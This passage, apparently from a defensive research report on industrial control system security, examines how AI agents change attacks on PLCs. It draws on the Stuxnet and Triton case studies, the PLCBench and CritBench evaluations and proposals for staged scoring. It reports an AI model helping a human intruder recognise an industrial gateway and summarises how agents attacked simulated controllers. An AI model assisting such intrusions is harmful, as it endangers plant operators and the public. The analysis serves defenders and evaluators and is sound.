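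Help Net Security argues that Monterrey shows AI beginning to close this gap, because Claude explained the importance of a gateway that its user had not known about. But recognising a valuable target is different from knowing how to damage the equipment behind it, which Claude never had an opportunity to try. Kaspersky ICS CERT expects public AI models to accumulate knowledge that attackers will exploit, because industrial companies increasingly bring their engineering problems to these models. Whether the models accumulate it depends on what developers use for training, and Kaspersky offers no evidence about that.

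### Water and power incidents with no known link to AI

Attackers can also obtain a plant's private information without AI. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe is linked to Iran has targeted PLCs at American water systems, energy companies and government facilities. The controllers were Rockwell Automation CompactLogix and Micro850 models exposed to the internet. According to Help Net Security, the attackers connected to them with the manufacturer's own configuration software and did not need to exploit a software flaw.

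The attackers copied project files and falsified the readings on operators' screens. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model only inferred that it could deceive operators this way. The stolen files may be the greater long-term concern, because they can contain the control program and the variable names that ZionSiphon's author lacked. The manufacturer's software composed the messages, so the attackers did not need to know the protocol.

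No known evidence connects AI to this campaign or to the attacks on more than 30 targets in Minnesota that the security company Anomali dates to 29 and 30 July 2026. The attribution of the Minnesota attacks to the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers is Anomali's own. These incidents should not count as evidence of what AI agents can do, even though they happened while agents were improving quickly.

### How often attacks have physical effects

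Attacks that disrupt physical operations are uncommon in the public record. Ginter and colleagues counted 57 deliberate attacks of this kind on factories, transport, buildings and infrastructure in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. They work for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells industrial security equipment, and for ICS STRIVE, a database of incidents. They consider the count an underestimate because they include only public cases in which they have high confidence.

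Most of these attacks probably involved no tampering with a controller. The count includes any attack on office computers that stopped physical work, such as the one that closed Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for over a month. It excludes the Polish attack, which damaged industrial devices but did not interrupt power or heat.

In earlier years, direct interference with operational technology (OT) caused about 30% of the disruptions. The same share of the 57 attacks in 2025 would be about 17, but this is only a rough guide. For 65% of the 2025 cases (about 37), public reports did not explain how the attack affected operations.

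A count of successful attacks also can't reveal how often attackers succeed:

Reported cases = attempts × chance of success × chance that someone detects and reports the attack

The number of reported intrusions does not show how skilled attackers are, because it leaves out failed attempts. If half of all successful attacks become public, ten reported cases could come from 1,000 attempts with a 2% success rate or from 20 attempts that all succeeded. Attacks that use AI are counted as such only if investigators recognise its role, so even fewer of them are known.

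The shortage of AI attacks on machinery also doesn't show that models are worse at industrial work than at web work. Kaspersky ICS CERT's review of the second quarter of 2026 mainly covers phishing, spying and ransomware against industrial companies. In several cases, attackers had used AI to write ordinary Windows malware. Most criminals want data or money, and wrecking a compressor provides neither, so they would mostly use AI against office computers even if it were equally good at attacking PLCs.

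When Ginter and colleagues published their 2025 figures, they knew of no public report of a truly independent AI attack on industrial automation. The Monterrey attempt does not qualify as one, because a person directed the intrusion and Claude never got past the gateway's login page.

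## Whether operational technology security is a separate problem

Many specialists consider operational technology (OT) security a separate discipline because of cases like the Israeli cold rooms, which an intruder wrecked without running malware on the controllers and refrigeration engineers had to repair. Others answer that intruders usually reach a plant through office computers, with the same tools they would use anywhere else.

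The two sides are often answering different questions. Operational technology security could differ from other security in the techniques attackers use, the knowledge they need, the constraints on defenders or the consequences of an attack, and it could differ in some of these respects but not others. Results from AI agents bear mainly on techniques and knowledge. Even if agents were equally good at attacking every kind of target, a furnace would still be dangerous and hard to switch off for a software update.

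### Safety, uptime and old equipment

People who see OT security as separate usually begin with the consequences of an attack. An office security programme generally puts confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has altered the data), then availability. NIST puts safety first for OT and confidentiality last. *Webs of Deception* (Niskin, 2025) similarly distinguishes protecting data from protecting safety and production.

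Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, thought people overemphasised availability. In a talk reported in The CyberWire's *Process integrity as central to ICS security* (2019), he argued that operators must also be able to control a process, which includes stopping it when they need to. For example, a pump can be fully available even though operators can't switch it off.

These priorities limit what defenders can do. According to NIST, office equipment lasts three to five years and OT components last 10 to 15. Whole industrial systems can run for more than 20 years, long after the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. Plants often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead, so even a restart may be unacceptable. Some controllers also lack the memory to run security software.

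Yet NIST's approach is closer to treating OT as a difficult special case of computer security than as a different field. Many of the measures in its general catalogue of security controls apply to OT as written, and it publishes adaptations for the rest. It also recommends that companies integrate OT security with their existing security programme, under a team that includes IT staff, a control engineer and an operator.

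IEC 62443, the international series of standards for industrial security, defines its protection levels partly by what attackers know about industrial systems. The second level is meant to withstand attackers with few resources and generic skills, and the third those with moderate resources and skills specific to industrial systems. Resources and industrial skill therefore rise together on this scale, but AI could weaken that link. The Monterrey attacker seemed to know little about OT, but Claude still recognised the industrial gateway.

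MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes a catalogue of attack techniques called ATT&CK, with a separate matrix for industrial control systems. Some of the industrial techniques have no obvious equivalent in office IT, such as detecting and changing a controller's operating mode, which MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton* (2019) lists. Others are used against both kinds of system, such as adversary-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder secretly relays messages between two devices. The IT version, reproduced in Y-Security's *T1557 Adversary-in-the-Middle*, abuses common network protocols. To detect the industrial version, MITRE ATT&CK recommends looking for a Windows computer connected both to field devices and to somewhere unexpected. The separate matrix is therefore weak evidence that the techniques are separate.

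### An attack in two stages

A kill chain lists the steps an attacker has to complete, so that defenders can see where they might interrupt an attack. Analysts at Lockheed Martin published one for ordinary networks in 2011. Assante and Lee (2015) argued in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* that Lockheed Martin's version covers only the first half of a serious industrial attack.

In Stage 1, which closely resembles any other intrusion, the attacker researches the target, gets in, establishes a way to send commands, and looks for information. In Stage 2, the attacker uses that information to develop an attack on one particular plant, tests it on similar equipment, delivers it and carries it out. This stage is necessary because engineers design each control system around its process, so an attacker has to understand both to cause a chosen effect. Months may pass between the stages,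 and the defenders are unlikely to see the development work because it happens elsewhere.

How much work an attack takes depends on its goal. Assante and Lee rate simple disruption as much easier than manipulating a process in a planned way, and a repeatable attack as harder still. Stage 1 can also be the whole goal. The Havex malware collected information from thousands of sites over at least three years, through phishing emails, infected supplier websites and doctored software installers. Assante and Lee knew of no Stage 2 attack that followed.

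They conclude that well-designed industrial networks are easier to defend than office networks, because an attacker has more layers to cross and more work to do. The owner can lose this advantage, for instance by connecting a controller directly to the internet, which lets an attacker skip Stage 1.

AI may also weaken the argument if agents can learn a process while attacking it, because they may then not need the long second stage. Assante and Lee thought that only brazen attackers would develop an attack by experimenting on a working plant. PLCBench's agents did this, and GPT-5.5 usually succeeded within an hour. However, alert operators could notice such experiments.

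### Process comprehension

*On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* (Green, Krotofil and Abbasi, 2017) examines in more detail what an attacker has to learn. It defines process comprehension as an understanding of the parts and characteristics of a system that safely deliver its service, such as water treatment. This is broader than process knowledge because it also covers how the plant's computers represent the equipment. For example, an attacker needs to know both that overfilling a tank would cause harm and which number in which controller opens the valve.

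The researchers built a small water system from commercial equipment and planned how to overfill a tank without the operators noticing. The attack technique was well known and fairly simple. Working out what to change took much more effort, because no single device held all the necessary information. The engineer's copy of the control program might label an address as a particular valve, while the copy stored in the controller might contain only the address. More information was in the operator screens, the historian and the plant's drawings.

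Concealing the attack took extra work because physical effects, such as an overflowing tank, can't be erased the way logs on an office server sometimes can. To delay a response, the attacker has to deceive everyone who can see the process before changing it, which in the test system meant both the local operators and the remote control centre.

Green and colleagues conclude that an attacker without this detailed knowledge is unlikely to achieve more than obvious disruption. They also argue that the knowledge transfers poorly between sites. Two waterworks may treat water in the same way but differ in size, age and equipment, so an attacker would have to study each one.

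Later research qualifies this. *PCaaD* (2021) describes a way to automate part of the work by recognising standard functions in a controller's program. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) considers an attacker who has no detailed simulation of the plant and wants only to cause damage, such as an emergency shutdown. This attacker needs much less information than one who wants a precise and hidden effect.

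Some of the work that Green and colleagues found laborious also suits language models. Combining labels from drawings, screens and configuration files is mainly a reading task, and even the mid-range models in CritBench read substation files well. An intruder would still have to obtain the files, but Green and colleagues note that ordinary hacking tools can copy many of them from an engineer's computer. Agents could therefore help an intruder understand a plant faster, even without special skill with controllers.

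### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-documented example of target-specific engineering. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) combines an analysis of the code with photographs and television footage of the plant. It divides the attack into three layers: the ordinary computers that carried the malware, the industrial controllers that manipulated the process, and the physical equipment where the damage occurred, whose weak point was the gas centrifuges' fragile rotors.

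Stuxnet contained two different attacks on those rotors. The earlier one raised the gas pressure by interfering with a protection system, and fed recorded sensor readings to the controller's legitimate program so that everything seemed normal. The later one raised the rotors' speed from the usual 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up to speed, which took 50 minutes. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and can break each time.

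Langner thinks the aim was to wear out the centrifuges gradually, so that Iran's engineers would blame their own equipment. Choosing suitable pressures and speeds required a detailed understanding of one centrifuge design. Langner infers that the makers tested the attack on working centrifuges filled with uranium hexafluoride, because empty machines would have responded differently. He estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack.

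Previously unknown flaws in the operating system helped Stuxnet spread, but at the control-system level it used legitimate product features rather than software exploits. In Langner's words, "the worst vulnerabilities are not bugs, they are features." A manufacturer can fix a bug with a patch, but may need to redesign the product to remove a feature that customers rely on.

Langner argued that imitators of Stuxnet would not need a state's resources, although Stuxnet itself seems to support the view that operational technology security is a separate problem. Unlike a secret enrichment plant, power stations and chemical works use standard designs from a few suppliers. An engineer who knows one control system can use much of that knowledge at another site with the same product. Attackers could also save money by not hiding, and by accepting crude effects at many sites instead of a precise effect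 at one. Once someone had packaged the methods as software, its users would need far less skill.

This conflicts with the view of Green and colleagues that attackers have to study each facility separately, but the two arguments are about attackers with different goals. Attackers need site-specific knowledge most when they want a precise, hidden effect, and general knowledge may be enough to cause visible damage. The Polish attacks of December 2025, which did crude damage at many similar sites, fit Langner's prediction fairly well. Still, attacks with physical effects have remained rare in the 13 years since Langner wrote, perhaps because few people with the skill have wanted to carry them out.

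### Triton

The Triton malware, also known as Trisis, targeted the safety system of an industrial site in the Middle East and was discovered in 2017. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) reports that it worked on only one processor model in Schneider Electric's Triconex line and attacked a single controller each time it ran. Adapting it to another plant, even one with the same model, would have taken substantial work.

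The Triconex controllers used a proprietary protocol called TriStation. According to SecurityWeek, Triton's developers reverse-engineered a legitimate file to learn how the equipment worked. The protocol's obscurity did not prevent this, though it may have slowed them.

Dragos judged that an attacker could shut down the plant relatively easily, either by triggering the safety system when nothing was wrong or by making the operators doubt that system. Causing physical damage would be much harder, because the attacker would need to find a safety limit whose removal would let the process run out of control, with no mechanical backup such as a relief valve to prevent harm. Dragos doubted that anyone could learn all this by spying on a network.

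Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019) report in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the attackers "inadvertently caused a process shutdown" while manipulating the safety system. A skilled team could evidently send valid commands to the controllers without being able to predict the result. The shutdown was all they achieved, and it is unclear from the incident whether they could eventually have caused serious damage.

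Accounts differ on whether Triton exploited a software flaw. Dragos first reported finding no inherent vulnerability in Schneider Electric's products, but SecurityWeek later reported that the malware had used a previously unknown flaw in older versions. Dragos had not received all the malware's files when it wrote its report, which may explain the difference. Either way, the attack would probably have failed if the controller's physical key switch had been set to "run" mode, which blocks changes to the controller's program, but someone had left it in "program" mode.

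### How much of an attack is ordinary IT

Triton also supports the case for continuity. The attackers spent almost a year in one target's networks before they reached the safety system's engineering workstation, according to Computer Weekly's *Triton industrial malware group still active researchers warn*. In a second intrusion, they began on the corporate network and stole passwords with Mimikatz, a public tool, and a custom program, SecurityWeek reports. Researchers at FireEye, the security company that investigated, told defenders to pay more attention to ordinary computers. They say in Help Net Security's *TRITON attackers detected at another critical infrastructure facility* that attackers leave "a broad footprint in IT systems" that existing security tools can find.

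The attackers spent some of that year on normal IT work, but FireEye's researchers explained that industrial attacks take years because intruders have to learn about the process and build special tools. Without a breakdown of the time, the length of the intrusion doesn't show whether the IT work or the industrial work was harder.

Plants also run many Windows computers, and operators control some equipment through web pages. Many controllers accept commands from any device that can reach them over the network, so an attacker who gets that far may need neither a password nor an exploit. In this respect, a controller can be an easier target than a well-maintained web server.

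Isolating a plant from the internet does not fully protect it. Stuxnet probably entered Natanz on the computers or USB sticks of contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's. *ProvICS* (2026), a proposed system for detecting industrial intrusions, is designed for an attacker who scans the network, breaks into ordinary computers and finally changes set points or sensor values. It therefore tracks evidence across all three layers rather than only in the controllers.

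An attack can require deep physical knowledge but no OT skills. Help Net Security describes fast16, a sabotage program with core components from 2005. It ran entirely on ordinary computers, spreading through Windows networks and corrupting the results of engineering simulations. One of its triggers worked only in simulations of explosions and compression above 30 grams per cubic centimetre, a density relevant to nuclear weapons. Its makers needed rare knowledge of physics but did not need to know any industrial protocol.

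Ordinary IT monitoring can miss the last step of an attack, when the intruder manipulates the plant's equipment. *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time* (2023) found that attacks through a plant's normal SCADA tools could evade a detector that looked for unusual software activity, because opening a valve produces the same activity whether an operator or an intruder does it. The paper's alternative compares commands with the physical behaviour of the process. Defenders may therefore need to understand the process even when the attacker uses only a stolen password and the normal operator screen.

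### What specialists said about AI in 2026

In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner says that companies with physical systems need "completely different security governance and tooling". Thielemann worries that AI can learn from public technical drawings and process manuals, so that any determined attacker could understand an industrial control loop.

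Paddy Harrington of Forrester, another research firm, recommends the more familiar measures of finding every connection into a company's OT, removing those it doesn't need and putting a firewall on each of the rest. Harrington says most supposed air gaps (complete separation from other networks) disappeared long ago. Harrington also warns that large attack groups are building their own AI models from open-source ones and could use them to plan OT attacks.

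These positions are compatible because Harrington's advice would make it harder for an intruder to reach the equipment, while Thielemann is concerned with what an intruder could do after reaching it.

TechTarget also quotes Dragos's 2026 annual report, which found several groups mapping control loops and copying configuration files and alarm data. Dragos calls this "the removal of the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences, which seems too strong. The attackers who used Triton had reached the safety controllers and still caused an effect they did not intend. Mapping a control loop makes attackers more likely to cause the effect they want, but they still have to predict how the process will respond.

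Official statements tend to focus on attackers' skill. In their August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers, for example, US agencies emphasised how much AI reduces the expertise attackers need.

### Reaching, commanding and affecting a controller

The four questions are easier to answer if each attack is divided into three steps: reaching the controller, sending it a valid command and causing a chosen physical effect. The first step depends mostly on IT skills, the second on the protocol and the device's settings, and the third on the industrial process being controlled.

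Operational technology security differs least from other security in the techniques attackers use. In Booz Allen's laboratory, the models mostly relied on default passwords and normal device functions, and Forescout's PLC exploit used the kind of memory error found in ordinary programs. Industrial messages have their own formats, but CritBench's ready-made functions removed much of the difficulty of handling them for every model tested.

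The knowledge required differs more, both of the device or protocol and of the physical process. Many PLCBench runs stopped before the agent could read valid data, which suggests trouble with the device or protocol. Many others failed to sustain the physical effect, which suggests trouble with the process. GPT-5.5 rarely failed to sustain the effect, but four simulated tanks are much easier to understand than a cascade of centrifuges.

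Neither Cooling Tower nor the Monterrey intrusion helps with this question, because neither gives a separate measure of skill with industrial equipment.

Defenders' constraints and the consequences of an attack are clearly different in operational technology than in IT. In the refrigeration case, for example, restoring a backup could not have repaired the compressors. No agent test measured the defenders' constraints directly, because none involved a plant that had to keep operating.

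OT security therefore differs from IT security in its constraints and consequences, and partly in the knowledge it requires, but the techniques are mostly the same. Better agents could reduce the difference in knowledge without making a plant easier to patch or an accident less harmful.

### Scoring the stages separately

For evaluators, it follows that a single success rate hides too much. The chance of a chosen physical effect is:

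P(effect) = P(reach) × P(valid command given reach) × P(effect given valid command)

Consider two invented agents with almost the same overall score.

| Agent | Reaches the controller | Sends a valid command | Causes the effect | Overall | Overall with a perfect client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 90% | 24% | 81% |
| B | 30% | 90% | 90% | 24% | 27% |

Agent A is good at entering networks but struggles with the protocol. If someone publishes a client that works perfectly with the controller, Agent A's success rate more than triples. The same client hardly helps Agent B, whose main obstacle is the network. If an evaluator reports only that both agents succeed 24% of the time, defenders can't tell which one could suddenly become more dangerous.

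To measure each stage separately, evaluators could start some attempts on the office network, some beside the controller and some with a working client. The last group would test process knowledge even in models that cannot yet connect to the controller on their own. Evaluators should also give the agent a fixed budget for each stage.

Tests need to record unintended effects as a separate category, because recording only the intended effect could make a clumsy agent look harmless. The PLCBench runs that caused only a brief process disturbance count as failures at the assigned task, but a similar disturbance might stop production in a real plant, as Triton did.

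These scores also don't measure concealment. PLCBench, for example, did not require agents to hide their changes. Green and colleagues treat concealment as part of almost any targeted attack, and Langner estimates that it accounted for most of Stuxnet's cost. An agent that can overfill an unwatched tank may be far from able to do so while an operator watches the screen.

### IT defences in a running plant

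Many IT defences work well in OT, but some need changes because they can themselves stop a process. The table draws on NIST's guidance and Assante and Lee's warning about network scans.

| Measure | Use in a plant |
|---|---|
| Barriers between networks | Carry over well, with a buffer zone between the office and the plant |
| Multi-factor login for remote access | Carries over well |
| Separate accounts for office and plant | Carry over well, because a stolen office password then won't open the plant |
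| Software updates | Need testing first, and often a planned outage |
| Restarts | May interrupt a process that has to keep running |
| Active network scans | Can disrupt communications or make communication cards fail |
| Antivirus software | May not exist for a PLC, so a firewall that inspects messages may have to take its place |
| Strict access controls | Must not delay an operator in an emergency |

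The harmful cases are a reason to adapt the measures rather than abandon them. NIST still recommends installing updates promptly once staff have tested them. If an old controller cannot accept an update, a barrier in front of it can reduce the risk. Organisations also need people who understand both IT and control systems. This can be difficult in small utilities, where Niskin notes that the two teams often have separate managers and cultures.

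Plants have protections that offices seldom have, such as key switches on controllers and independent safety systems. Assante and Lee warn that putting the safety system on the same network as ordinary operations removes much of this advantage. Dragos describes a middle option in which a firewall lets the plant read the safety system's data but blocks attempts to change it.

NIST advises against relying on "security by obscurity", and the agents' results support this. GPT-5.5 gained access to all four PLCBench controllers without being told which protocol they used. Plants that use the same obscure protocol also share the same protection, so one published client can remove it from all of them.

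A plant's private details are a better secret, and Green and colleagues recommend restricting access to the files that connect controller addresses with physical equipment. Defenders should protect these files as carefully as passwords. A company can change a stolen password in a minute, but a stolen control program may remain accurate until engineers rebuild part of the plant. Attackers have been copying project files from American controllers since at least March 2026, so some owners should already plan for an intruder who knows their equipment well.
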